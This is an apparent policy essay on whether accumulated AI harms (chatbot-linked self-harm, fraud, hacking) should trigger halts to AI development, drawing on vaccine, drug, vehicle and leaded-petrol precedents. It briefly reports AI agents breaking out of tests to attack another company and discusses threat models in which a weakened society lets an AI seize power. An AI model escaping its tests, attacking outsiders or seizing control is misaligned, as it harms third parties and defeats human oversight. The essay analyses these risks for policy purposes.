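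CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) gives enough detail to compare these reports with a baseline. Before the vaccine went on sale, hospitals in New York recorded 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, so the number of cases to expect by chance in the week after a dose was

1,500,000 ÷ 52 × 51 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 15.

Twelve of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose, slightly fewer than chance would produce. The test for a doubling described earlier gives a score of 12 × 0.69 − 15 = −6.7, which is evidence against a doubling. But the baseline was uncertain, and *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* gives an American range of 18 to 56 cases per 100,000 infant-years. With the lowest figure, officials would have expected only five cases and the score would have been about +3, still below the 4.6 needed for an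 alarm.

CDC nevertheless recommended in July 1999 that doctors postpone the vaccine until November. VAERS receives reports of only some cases, so 12 reports probably meant many more cases. In trials before approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed the obstruction, compared with 1 of 4,633 others. That difference could have been due to chance, but it had led officials to list the condition as a possible side effect and ask for monitoring. CDC also had early results from two places where researchers searched hospital records instead of waiting for reports. In the week after a dose, the rate was 314 per 100,000 infant-years at a health-care provider in California, based on one infant, and 292 in Minnesota, based on three. Both rates were about six times the New York baseline.

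CDC considered none of this conclusive, but the agreement between the three sources raised "strong concerns". The rotavirus season was also still four to six months away in most of the country, so few infants would catch the disease because of the delay. Rotavirus hospitalized about 50,000 American children every year, and the same advice would have been much harder to justify in midwinter.

A national study confirmed the increased risk of intussusception, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* puts the risk at one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants. The manufacturer, Wyeth, withdrew the vaccine on October 15, 1999, in consultation with the FDA. By then there were 101 confirmed cases, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*. Few infants can have received the vaccine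 after July, so many of the additional cases were probably older ones identified only after the warning.

Each infant received at most three doses, so at least 500,000 had been exposed, and even the lower estimate implies 50 extra cases. A trigger based only on the number of reports would have missed these cases. Officials caught the problem because they already suspected it and had another source of data to check.

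### Six clots in 6.8 million doses

The Johnson & Johnson case comes much closer to the ideal, in which a few cases provide strong evidence. The FDA authorised the vaccine on February 27, 2021. By April 12, Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses, according to *A Review on Current COVID-19 Vaccines*, and six recipients had developed both a clot in the veins that drain the brain and a shortage of platelets, the blood cells that form clots. The combination is unusual because people who lack platelets usually bleed too easily. CDC and the FDA recommended a pause on April 13, and vaccination sites across the country stopped using the vaccine.

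When a condition is this rare, an error in the baseline hardly changes the result. Suppose, for illustration, that chance would have produced 0.1 such cases among these recipients and that officials were testing for a tenfold rise. In the test described earlier, each case adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the evidence, and the expected cases subtract 9 × 0.1 = 0.9. The third case brings the total to 6.0, past the threshold of 4.6. If the true baseline were five times as high, the total would pass the threshold at the fourth case instead. For suicides among chatbot users, a far smaller error in the baseline could determine whether the total passes the threshold.

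Other COVID-19 vaccines also gave officials good comparisons. Nobody had reported the combination after either of the two mRNA vaccines, which far more Americans had received. Shay, Gee and colleagues (2021) note in *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* that doctors in Europe had described similar clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine, which uses a related technology. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* later concluded that the vaccine caused the syndrome, citing its distinctive features, the short interval after vaccination and a plausible biological mechanism.

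The pause lasted ten days. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports that by April 21 doctors had confirmed 15 clotting cases in 7.98 million doses. Thirteen were in women aged 18 to 49, and three of the patients had died. CDC's expert advisory committee then compared the clots with the illness that the vaccine would prevent. A model predicted that resuming vaccination at half its earlier pace would lead to 26 more clotting cases over six months and between 586 and 1,435 fewer deaths from COVID-19. The committee voted 10 to 4 to resume. Those who voted against wanted a stronger warning for younger women, for whom the balance was much closer. For every million doses given to that group, the model predicted that vaccination would cause seven clotting cases and prevent six deaths and 56 intensive-care admissions.

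So officials paused the vaccine because of the harm alone, then resumed its use after weighing the harm against the benefits. That order is sensible when the pause is short and people have alternatives, as they did here. The pause still did some damage, as the share of Americans willing to take this vaccine fell from 49% beforehand to 19% on April 19. Even after use resumed, the committee advised people in December 2021 to choose an mRNA vaccine if they could.

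### Vioxx and a common harm

Vioxx (rofecoxib) went on sale in May 1999, and more than 80 million people took it, many of them for arthritis. Heart attacks are common among older people, so a doctor whose patient had one while taking Vioxx would have had little reason to suspect the drug. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, note that voluntary reporting misses more than 90% of serious drug reactions by some estimates, and is especially poor at detecting increases in common conditions.

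The first strong warning came from the VIGOR trial, which compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen. According to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases*, the FDA received the results in June 2000. Heart attacks had occurred in 0.5% of patients on Vioxx and 0.1% of those on naproxen. Nobody took a placebo, so the difference could mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Many experts at first preferred the second explanation. This was in effect a dispute over the baseline, and it delayed action for years. The drug's label gained a warning in April 2002.

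The trial that ended sales, APPROVe, was designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. It assigned 2,587 patients to Vioxx or a placebo for three years (*Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008)). *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health* reports 1.5 heart attacks or strokes per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.78 on the placebo. The difference became apparent only after 18 months of treatment. Comparing Vioxx with a placebo settled the argument about the baseline. Merck, the manufacturer, withdrew the drug worldwide in September 2004 without an order from the FDA.

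Five years later, Joseph Ross and colleagues claimed that the danger had been visible long before. They pooled 30 of Merck's placebo-controlled trials, with 20,152 participants. The news service HealthDay reports that 21 of the trials had finished by December 2000 and already showed a rate of deaths and clot-related events 2.18 times as high on Vioxx as on placebo. Merck told MDedge, a medical news site, that the analysis used "flawed methods". All of its authors had consulted for people suing Merck, and Merck had an obvious interest in the opposite answer. In 2004, *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* judged that conclusive evidence from large enough randomised trials had been lacking before APPROVe. Both views could be right, because evidence that falls short of proof may still justify warning patients or starting a dedicated trial. Nobody had decided in advance how much evidence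 would be enough.

Medical records might also have given an earlier warning. Moslemzadeh and colleagues studied British patients who had taken Vioxx, 3,218 of whom later had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. When they compared these patients with similar people who had had none of these events, current use of Vioxx was associated with an 18% higher risk, and the association became clear three years after launch. They then compared each patient's use of the drug in the three months before the event with that patient's use in earlier periods, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people. Here the risk was 83% higher, and the association became clear after two years, in 2001. The researchers already knew which risk to look for, and they acknowledge that rising prescriptions can inflate the second estimate.

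A researcher could apply the same method to chatbots by comparing a person's use just before a crisis with their use in calmer months. But distress can itself lead people to use a chatbot, whereas an oncoming heart attack rarely leads people to take an arthritis painkiller.

A trial like APPROVe would not settle the question for suicide either, because suicide is too rare. APPROVe could detect a near-doubling of heart attacks and strokes with fewer than 2,600 patients because these events were almost 90 times as common in its placebo group as suicide is worldwide.

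The total harm from Vioxx also remains very uncertain. Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a possible 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events. That figure comes from multiplying an excess of 16 per 1,000 patients in APPROVe by 80 million users, which assumes everyone took the drug for as long as the trial's participants. If each user had taken it for one month at the same excess rate, the total would be about 48,000. For a cumulative trigger, the number of users is a poor measure of exposure without data on how long they used the product.

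### A significant number of broken wheels

American vehicle-safety law can address a pattern of failures without requiring a fixed number of them or proof of what caused each one. General Motors had sold about 200,000 pickup trucks with a type of three-piece wheel that sometimes broke. In September 1968, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote to the federal safety agency about an accident that injured someone. General Motors found 53 failures in its records but blamed owners for overloading their trucks. It sent warnings in 1969 and then offered free replacement wheels for about 50,000 trucks fitted with campers or other special bodies. The agency kept investigating the rest, and in November 1970 it directed the company to notify their owners of a defect. General Motors refused, and the government sued.

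In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a vehicle part is defective if it suffers a "significant number of failures" in normal operation, which includes misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee but excludes ordinary ageing and wear. The court rejected the government's argument that a large number of failures was enough, whatever the cause, and General Motors' argument that only failures in trucks whose owners had followed its instructions should count.

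A "significant" number of failures meant only one that was not trivial. What counts as significant depends on the part's failure rate, the failure rate of comparable parts and the part's importance to safety. The government had sworn statements from 160 owners about 436 failures, and a statistician estimated that it could have documented 1,503 by contacting every owner it knew of. Even the larger number is less than 0.2% of the 810,000 wheels sold. The court considered the evidence clearly sufficient because a wheel should last as long as the truck and can cause a serious accident when it breaks.

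Once the government has shown a significant number of failures, it doesn't have to explain each one, and the manufacturer has to prove that extreme and unforeseeable misuse caused them. But some owners' statements described very heavy loads, so the D.C. Circuit sent the case back for a trial on that point. Almost seven years after Nader's letter, the dispute over the remaining trucks was still unresolved.

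A similar test for chatbots would let a state count replies that encouraged self-harm as failures without proving that any of them caused a death, which is the hardest part of the lawsuits described earlier. A company could not blame misuse if it could foresee that people in distress would use the product that way. But unlike a working wheel, which never breaks, every chatbot sometimes gives bad replies, so a court would probably have to compare one chatbot's failure rate with those of its rivals. That comparison would not show a defect if all of them failed equally often.

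The test also works less well when the failure is a common event. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), a federal trial court applied the same standard to cars whose brakes allegedly made them skid, and General Motors won. Cars of every make skid at times, so a skid is much weaker evidence of a defect than a broken wheel is.

### Seventy years of leaded petrol

Leaded petrol was a whole class of product that disappeared because of diffuse harm. Companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to make engines run smoothly. In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after acute lead poisoning, and the main supplier suspended sales the following spring. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General examined drivers and garage workers and found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. This discrete event had stopped sales for about a year, while the slower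 harm to the public, especially to children's mental development, did not end American sales for road vehicles until 1996.

No doctor could attribute a particular child's learning difficulties to leaded petrol, and children also took in lead from paint, food and water. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. Ethyl Corporation, a major supplier of lead additives, argued that the agency had to show that lead from petrol was dangerous on its own. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit disagreed and let the agency consider how much petrol added to people's total exposure. The same reasoning would apply to fraud, where AI is often only one contributor to a loss.

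The evidence then became unusually good. A national health survey found that the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely tracking the fall in lead used in petrol. The EPA lowered the limit on lead in petrol by about 90% in 1985 and 1986. Researchers have no comparable measure of how much AI contributes to fraud or distress.

Countries phased out leaded petrol partly to protect health and partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers began fitting in the 1970s to reduce other pollution. New cars therefore needed unleaded petrol anyway, and it worked just as well in them. Even so, Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021.

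### Which AI harms look like which case?

The two vaccine cases had several advantages that most cases of AI harm lack. Doctors could confirm the injury with a scan or a blood test, and it usually followed within days of a dose. Officials knew roughly how many doses people had received, and they knew from earlier trials or foreign reports what to look for. Stopping also carried fairly little risk, because rotavirus was out of season in one case and other COVID-19 vaccines were available in the other.

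Suicide among chatbot users is closer to the Vioxx case. It is common in a population of a billion, has many other causes, and may follow months of conversation. Developers at least know who used their product and for how long, which Merck mostly did not. A few psychiatric cases are more distinctive. If people with no history of psychosis began to share the same unusual delusion, and each had first encountered it in conversations with the same model, a handful of cases could justify a product withdrawal, much as six clots did.

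AI-enabled fraud most resembles the case of leaded petrol, because AI adds an unknown amount to losses that have several causes. When criminals use a model to help with an ordinary intrusion, the result looks like any other intrusion, so investigators have even less evidence than they had with Vioxx. AI's role is easier to establish when a developer's own agent breaks out of a test and attacks another company, because the baseline rate of such attacks is close to zero and the logs record what happened. OpenAI and Anthropic responded to such break-ins about as quickly as health officials responded to the clots.

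Nobody in these cases stopped research in the field. After RotaShield, two other companies tested new rotavirus vaccines in large safety trials. *Childhood Intussusception* reports that these trials ruled out a risk as high as RotaShield's, and that about 45 countries introduced the vaccines. Later monitoring in some countries found one or two extra bowel obstructions per 100,000 infants, roughly a tenth of RotaShield's rate, and health authorities accepted that risk. In effect, their limit was somewhere between the two rates, though they had not set it in advance.

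Regulators didn't remove every painkiller similar to Vioxx from the market. *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health* describes a pooled analysis of six trials in which one such drug, celecoxib, carried 1.6 times the cardiovascular risk of a placebo, and about three times at the highest dose, but it stayed on sale. General Motors had dropped the three-piece wheel after its 1965 models, before the investigation of the wheel began, and it kept designing trucks throughout the dispute.

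These precedents therefore support withdrawing a harmful chatbot much more than they support halting the development of new ones. If officials had stopped all work on rotavirus vaccines in 1999, the safer vaccines would have come later or not at all. But the comparison is limited, because an experimental vaccine can injure only the volunteers who receive it, whereas the models that broke into Hugging Face harmed an outside company during a test.

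## Would halting frontier development reduce these harms?

A halt to frontier development would do little for people harmed by today's chatbots or robbed by scammers using today's models, because those models would stay in use. It could stop some harms from growing, especially hacking, since each more capable model helps attackers. The better arguments for a halt use the harm as evidence that society or the developers can't safely handle the next models. But most of these arguments support only withdrawing a product or banning the release of new models, not halting training.

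### Models already in use

The argument that a halt would miss its target has four premises:

1. The harm comes from models that people already use.
2. A halt to training leaves those models running.
3. Withdrawing them would not stop criminals, who can switch to models they have downloaded.
4. Newer models are safer for users in distress, so a halt would keep those users on worse ones.

If all four are true, a halt would not reduce the harm and might increase it.

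Supporters of a halt often accept that it would leave current models running. Manheim (2023), in *What's in a Pause?*, part of an online debate about pausing AI, assumed that a moratorium would cover only systems more dangerous than existing ones. An authority could also restrict inference, but that would take chatbots away from everyone, including the people they help.

Some of the harm in coming years, however, will come from models that don't exist yet. GPT-4o, for example, is the subject of several lawsuits. Halting development while it was still in training would have prevented whatever harm it went on to cause, though many of its users would presumably have talked to an older model instead.

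A halt would do little to reduce scams. Nobody can take back the copies of a model once its developer has published the weights, and models that write convincing messages today would still do so after a halt. Hackers gain more from each improvement in models than scammers do. If a halt kept a model with much greater hacking ability from the public, criminals would have to use weaker ones, at least until a developer outside the halt caught up.

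The claim that newer models are safer for users in distress rests mainly on developers' own tests, and the independent tests described earlier provide little evidence about long conversations. Anthropic's study of Claude even found tentative evidence that problematic conversations had become more common.

Even if newer models are safer per conversation, they may attract more use. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that American conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm tripled to 12 million in 2025, while the share of bad responses fell from 60% to a third. If a halt had kept the share at 60% and use had still tripled, there would have been 7.2 million bad responses in 2025 instead of 4 million. The halt would have reduced the number of bad responses only if use had stayed below about 6.7 million conversations, for example because the older models were less appealing. The estimates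 are too rough to show whether a halt would have helped.

A halt could also allow safety updates to existing models, such as OpenAI's October 2025 update. These updates don't obviously require a more capable model.

| Harm | Effect of a product withdrawal | Effect of a ban on releasing new models | Effect of a halt to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-linked self-harm | Ends contact with that model, including any help it gave | Avoids new risks but may delay improvements | Much the same as a ban on release |
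| Fraud | Small, because scammers can switch models | Small, because existing models write well enough | Small, for the same reason |
| Hacking | Some, if criminals can't get an equally good model | Keeps new abilities from most criminals | Also prevents the theft of new models |
| Break-ins by a model under test | None, because the model is not yet on sale | None | Prevents them in models not yet trained |

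### A fire in the basement

Manheim compared current harm to a fire in a basement that has not yet reached the people in the attic. He argued that AI was already doing significant damage and would soon do more if governments ignored the growing risks. A commenter objected that pausing frontier models would not reduce the harms Manheim described. The commenter said that some came from specialised systems, such as a model for designing molecules, and that they knew of no compelling example involving a cutting-edge language model. Manheim replied that governments needed to track computing power in both cases.

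The objection is partly outdated, since families and states now blame general-purpose chatbots for deaths. But pausing new models still doesn't fix existing ones, and Manheim largely agreed. He wanted countries to pass laws that, from 2025, would ban training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body had reviewed it. He acknowledged that this would not help with the most obvious immediate risks, for which he proposed monitoring and better enforcement of existing law.

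Another commenter argued that enforcing copyright and privacy law would by itself stop frontier development, because developers break these laws when they collect training data. If courts agreed, training could halt. But the halt would depend on how developers got their data rather than on how many people their products had harmed.

### Too many alarms

Halting over lesser harms might make it harder to halt over a greater one. Governments and the public may tolerate only a limited number of halts, and after several over harms such as fraud, they may ignore a warning about a model that can help make a pathogen. If a cumulative trigger caused one halt a year, and people considered each one needless and became 10% less willing to accept the next, their willingness would fall to about 35% of its original level after ten years (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The 10% is an assumption, and the true effect might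 be close to zero.

*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers pause when one of them discovers a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Schuett, who helped to design the scheme, said in Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* that it might lead to many pauses as developers identified more dangerous systems. He considered it more realistic than the single six-month moratorium proposed by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. Each pause would respond to a specific dangerous model, whereas high total fraud losses need not mean that the next model is dangerous.

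Practice might also make later pauses easier. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training more than once in 2026, but those pauses were voluntary and mostly short, so they are weak evidence of how people would react to repeated halts imposed by a government. The risk of fatigue is a good reason to use product withdrawals for lesser harms and reserve training halts for harms that bear on future models.

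### How small disruptions could end in collapse

Small harms might together cause the kind of catastrophe that halts are meant to prevent. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, explains how in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. The usual view, which she calls decisive, is that AI would cause one through an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. The philosopher Toby Ord treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", which excludes gradual accumulation by definition.

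Kasirzadeh proposes a second, accumulative path:

1. Different AI systems cause separate disruptions, each in a limited part of the economy, politics or the military.
2. The disruptions spread to connected areas and make one another worse.
3. Society loses resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover.
4. A shock that society would once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

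A simple model shows how much resilience could matter. Suppose that shocks larger than size x occur on average once every x years, and that a society with resilience R survives any shock smaller than R. If R is 200, a fatal shock comes about once in 200 years. If years of small disruptions reduce R to 50, one comes about once in 50 years, even though shocks are no more frequent. Society may seem to be coping well until the fatal shock comes, and a trigger for halting development that counts deaths or dollars doesn't measure R.

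Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. Fake images and tailored propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals control huge networks of household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets, and people who no longer trust their governments or the news riot instead of cooperating. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

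This case is awkward for a cumulative trigger because it ends in a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids, a discrete catastrophe that a single-event rule would catch. A halt at that point would come too late, because society would already be damaged and the models behind the attack would already exist. To help, a cumulative trigger would have to go off years earlier, in response to lost trust or dependence on AI, which are much harder to measure than deaths.

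Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites COVID-19's disruption of economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that disruption can spread, but the world recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Interconnection also lets unaffected regions help affected ones.

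She answers another objection, that the process is too complex to track, by calling for better monitoring and computer simulations. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative path is less plausible than the decisive one. But she acknowledges that researchers still lack good ways to identify warning signs and calculate how smaller risks combine, so it is hard to say how plausible either path is.

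The hypothesis would gain support if hospitals or banks took longer to recover from cyberattacks of a given size as they came to depend on AI, or if a failure in one sector did more damage in others than it used to. More fraud or distress would be weaker evidence, and not enough to confirm the hypothesis. Evidence against it would be recovery staying as fast as before, or AI helping defenders more than attackers. British bank customers' losses to scams were only slightly higher in 2025 than in 2020, although scammers had much better tools, which suggests that at least one system has adapted so far.

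Much of the support is expert opinion. In *Expert Assessment* (2025), a paper on AI's environmental risks, a specialist in food and water security warned that relying too heavily on any one technology reduces the resilience that comes from diverse crops and techniques. This is plausible, but farmers could rely too heavily on simple software, and a halt to frontier training would not prevent that.

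For accumulative risk, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share data, much as financial regulators do. She reserves central control of advanced AI development, similar to nuclear non-proliferation, for decisive risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise places much of the management of gradual loss of control after development, in how society integrates AI and provides for people whose jobs disappear. The case for halting training on this basis also depends on new models wearing down resilience faster than society can restore it. Even then, existing models might keep causing damage after a halt as more people used them.

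### When no accident comes

Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to question whether accidents would prompt a ban in time. She is responding to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who describe several ways humanity might survive powerful AI. One is that people ban it, which they think a serious accident is more likely to bring about than careful reflection.

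Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held smaller and smaller cash reserves. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its trouble did not lead to stricter rules. Eventually, reserves across the system were so low that a shock could spread. If AI weakens society in the same way, a serious accident may not happen until it is too late for a ban to help. The count of visible harms might also stay low, so a trigger based on cumulative harm wouldn't necessarily work better than one based on a single catastrophe.

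One proposal is to test resilience directly, as central banks now do with stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could meet its obligations after a sudden shock. A similar test for AI might check whether a hospital could treat its patients for a week without its AI systems. If it couldn't, the obvious remedy would be a backup system or less reliance on AI, not a halt to training.

Vredenburgh also argues that if the danger comes from widespread use, it will remain after AI reaches a technical limit and stops improving. A halt to training would stop AI from improving too, so it would leave this danger in place.

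Vredenburgh's discussion of the precautionary principle offers more support for a ban on releases. Roughly, the principle is that decision-makers should avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. Suppose they consider a 1% chance of collapse too high, and each release adds 0.1 percentage points. No single release exceeds the limit, but 20 releases together create a risk of about 2%. If decision-makers assess releases together, they should refuse the next one once the total would exceed 1%. But Vredenburgh notes that the principle does not determine whether to assess decisions singly or together. She doubts that politicians will choose the longer view, given their record on climate change.

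She also raises a moral problem. A regulator who wants a ban might deliberately keep safety rules weak, hoping for an accident that helps bring one about, which would treat the victims as a mere means. A cumulative trigger creates a similar temptation to tolerate poor safeguards until total harm reaches the limit. The objection does not apply to officials who set a limit and sincerely try to keep total harm below it.

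### A weakened society and a more dangerous model

Accumulated harm might also make future models more dangerous. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that several AI harms could interact, making their combined effect much worse than their sum and possibly causing an existential catastrophe. Each harm may use up capacity society needs to deal with the others. COVID-19, for example, left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks. Repeated disasters can leave people defeatist, and disinformation can stop them from agreeing on what the problem is. Rising inequality may also shield the most powerful people from the damage, giving them less reason to act.

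Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate. He deliberately focuses on what could go wrong, and grants that a dramatic accident might instead lead to careful regulation that also reduces other harms.

Part of his argument links these harms directly to a halt in training. A society that has lost much of its ability to respond would be less likely to notice a dangerous AI system, agree on what to do and stop it, so a less capable system could seize power. If so, a model that developers could have trained safely in a healthy society might be too dangerous to train in a weakened one. A halt could then be justified even if it didn't reduce fraud or self-harm, and it could end when society had recovered. But we would need evidence that society's ability to respond had declined, and rising fraud losses alone don't show that.

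Bales tentatively suggests limiting the concentration of power and protecting society's ability to deal with problems. Governments could do much of this without stopping AI development.

### What the harm reveals about control

Another argument for a halt is that if developers can't reliably get the behaviour they want from current models, they may not manage it with more capable ones trained by similar methods. OpenAI did not want ChatGPT to encourage self-harm, yet 9% of its October 2025 model's replies in difficult test conversations failed the company's own standards. Manheim also called for caution about larger models because they can gain abilities unpredictably.

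How strongly accumulated harm indicates that developers have poor control over their models depends on what caused it. A model that writes a persuasive message for a scammer is following its user's instructions, which is predictable behaviour, though it may show that the model's safeguards are weak. If OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable, as eight states allege, some of the harm reflects a commercial choice and is evidence about the company's incentives rather than its ability to control a model. A chatbot that confirms a delusion despite its developer's efforts to prevent this is better evidence of poor control.

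The number of victims also matters less here than whether the developer predicted the problem. Suppose a developer predicts that a new model will give a harmful reply in one of every 10,000 conversations about suicide, and outside researchers find one in 500. The developer underestimated the rate by a factor of 20, which is a good reason to distrust its predictions about its next model even if nobody has died. If many people die but harmful replies are as rare as predicted, the developer did understand how the model would behave, though the product may still be unacceptable.

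Developers can reply that they correct mistakes after release, which is reasonable when early failures are small and reversible, but not when a model's first serious failure could be helping someone make a biological weapon. The argument therefore supports a ban on release until independent tests confirm the developer's predictions. It supports a halt to training only if a model could do serious damage before release. The break-ins of 2026 are much better evidence of that danger than chatbot-linked self-harm is.

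### Deterrence

The threat of a halt might also reduce harm by giving developers a financial reason to adopt safeguards. If a halt would cost a developer $2 billion, a safeguard that cut the chance of a halt by ten percentage points would be worth up to $200 million. If the only threat were California's maximum penalty of $1 million, the same safeguard would be worth $100,000.

But the incentive is much weaker when the halt applies to the whole sector. If five developers each cause a fifth of the harm, a company that eliminates its own share may still have to stop because of the other four. A threat to halt only one developer's product or next release avoids this problem. It is also a stronger deterrent, because rivals could overtake the company during the halt.

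Any such threat also gives developers a reason not to look for harm, and it works only if they believe it. Most companies would not expect a government to shut down AI training because of a rise in small frauds, but they might well expect it to ban a chatbot.

### Time for rules and evidence

Some supporters want a halt mainly to gain time. In the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, another essay from the same debate, one writer defended a pause as a stop-gap that would enable stronger international regulation. Someone questioned in reply how this differed from a temporary pause. One possible difference is that a stop-gap would last until the rules existed, while a temporary pause might expire before then. Manheim thought a voluntary six-month pause could be a valuable signal but was otherwise a distraction from building institutions that could enforce a lasting agreement.

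Most training pauses in 2026 lasted weeks, which was enough time to secure some training environments but not to write and enforce a law. New York's RAISE Act, for example, takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it. *We're Not Ready* argues that sufficient protection against the risks of advanced AI would require huge advances in information security and in alignment (the science of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and that even decades might not be enough. A halt on those grounds would last far longer than any that developers have tried, and it would be justified by the danger of future models. Legislators can set age limits for chatbots or make banks refund fraud victims while training continues.

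Researchers who study diffuse harm also need time to collect evidence. The FBI's loss figures can come out 15 months after a theft. By then, a developer that releases a new model every three months will have released five more, which makes it very hard to tell which model, if any, caused a rise in losses. Longer gaps between releases would let researchers measure one model's effects before another replaced it. This is a reason to delay releases, but developers could keep training new models in the meantime.

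## How could a cumulative trigger be written?

Much of the wording for a cumulative trigger already exists in other fields. Banks in the EU must count small computer failures together when they share a cause, English courts decide whether thousands of insurance claims count as one, and makers of medical devices must report a rise in minor incidents. These rules lead to a report or a payment, and none of them stops an industry, but a legislator could still combine parts of them into a trigger for AI. The example below would detect a doubling of chatbot-linked self-harm within about four months and would first lead to an investigation, not a halt. It couldn't be used today because nobody links the records it needs.

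### Failures with the same cause

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major computer incidents. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines an incident as major if it affects critical services and either involves a malicious intrusion that may cause data losses or passes at least two other thresholds. Those thresholds include more than 100,000 affected clients (or 10% of the clients who use the service), a duration of more than 24 hours, an impact in two or more EU countries, and costs above €100,000.

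Smaller incidents count as one major incident if they meet three conditions:

1. They have occurred at least twice within six months.
2. They have the same apparent root cause.
3. Together they pass the test for a major incident.

Firms must look for such patterns every month, though very small firms and some others are exempt.

Suppose one software fault causes three failures in four months at a bank with two million app users. Each failure lasts half an hour, affects a different 40,000 clients and costs €40,000, so none passes a threshold. Together they affect 120,000 clients and cost €120,000, which passes two thresholds, so the bank must report them as one major incident. If a power cut had caused the second failure, the other two would add up to only 80,000 clients and €80,000, and the bank would not have to report anything.

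The Commission's reason for the rule is that recurring incidents can indicate serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk. People who want to count accumulated AI harm as evidence about a developer make much the same argument. The word "apparent" is also useful, because it presumably means a firm can't delay reporting until it has proved the cause.

The rule has two limits that matter for AI. Each firm combines only its own incidents, so a fault that affects ten banks once each would not count as recurring at any of them. The rule also requires only an aggregated report from the firm, according to Springlex's *Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025), a copy of the EU text. The EU's wider cybersecurity rules have the same three conditions, according to Springlex's *Recurring incidents* (2024).

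Gomez and colleagues modelled their aggregation rule on DORA's. It groups incidents that share a technical, capability or contextual cause, with a separate time window for each kind. If unconnected gangs used the same ability of one model to break into 25,000 small firms, an official could treat the break-ins as one case. But nearly all AI-enabled fraud depends on a model's ability to write convincing text, so a rule based on shared capabilities might treat almost all of it as one case.

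### One claim or 22,000?

Insurers and their customers often go to court over how broad a shared cause can be. The leading English case, which the House of Lords decided in 2003, concerned banks that had sold people private pensions without properly comparing them with the workplace schemes they would replace. Customers brought around 22,000 claims, according to Insurance Post's *Mis-selling claim hit by aggregation failure*. *House of Lords overturn Court of Appeal decision on aggregation*, a summary by the law firm CMS, puts their total at about £125 million, with none above £35,000. The banks' insurance covered only the part of each claim above £1 million, so the insurer owed nothing if the claims counted separately and nearly all of the money if they counted as one.

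The policy combined claims that resulted from "any single act or omission (or related series of acts or omissions)". The trial judge found a single omission, the managers' failure to train their sales staff. The Court of Appeal disagreed but held that the sales were a related series, because they were very similar and had a common origin. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously rejected both views. It held that each claim arose from a separate failure to give proper advice, and that the poor training behind those failures was not enough to combine the claims.

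CMS notes that wider wording, such as "originating cause", might have led to a different result. In *Spire Healthcare Ltd v Royal and Sun Alliance Insurance Ltd* (2022), hundreds of patients had claims over a surgeon's misconduct over 14 years, and the policy combined all claims from "one source or original cause". The Court of Appeal held that the surgeon himself, his dishonesty, his practice of operating without informed consent, or his disregard for his patients' welfare could each connect the claims (MacKenzie, 2022). HFW's *Spire v RSA* (2022) explains that this wording permits a broad search for a unifying factor. A policy that refers to "related" transactions is somewhat narrower. The Supreme Court held in 2017 that such transactions must be interconnected (UKSC Blog, *New Judgment*, 2017).

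If 600 people died after conversations with a poorly trained chatbot, a court that followed the House of Lords in the pension case might treat each conversation as a separate failure, even though the same training lay behind all of them. Under the wording in the surgeon's case, the model could be the single source of all the deaths. English insurance rulings don't bind a court in California, but they suggest that a few words in a statute could decide whether the deaths count together. "One source" may be too broad for a halt trigger, because it could combine every harm from a developer's products. The wording "the same type of failure in the same version of a model" would be safer.

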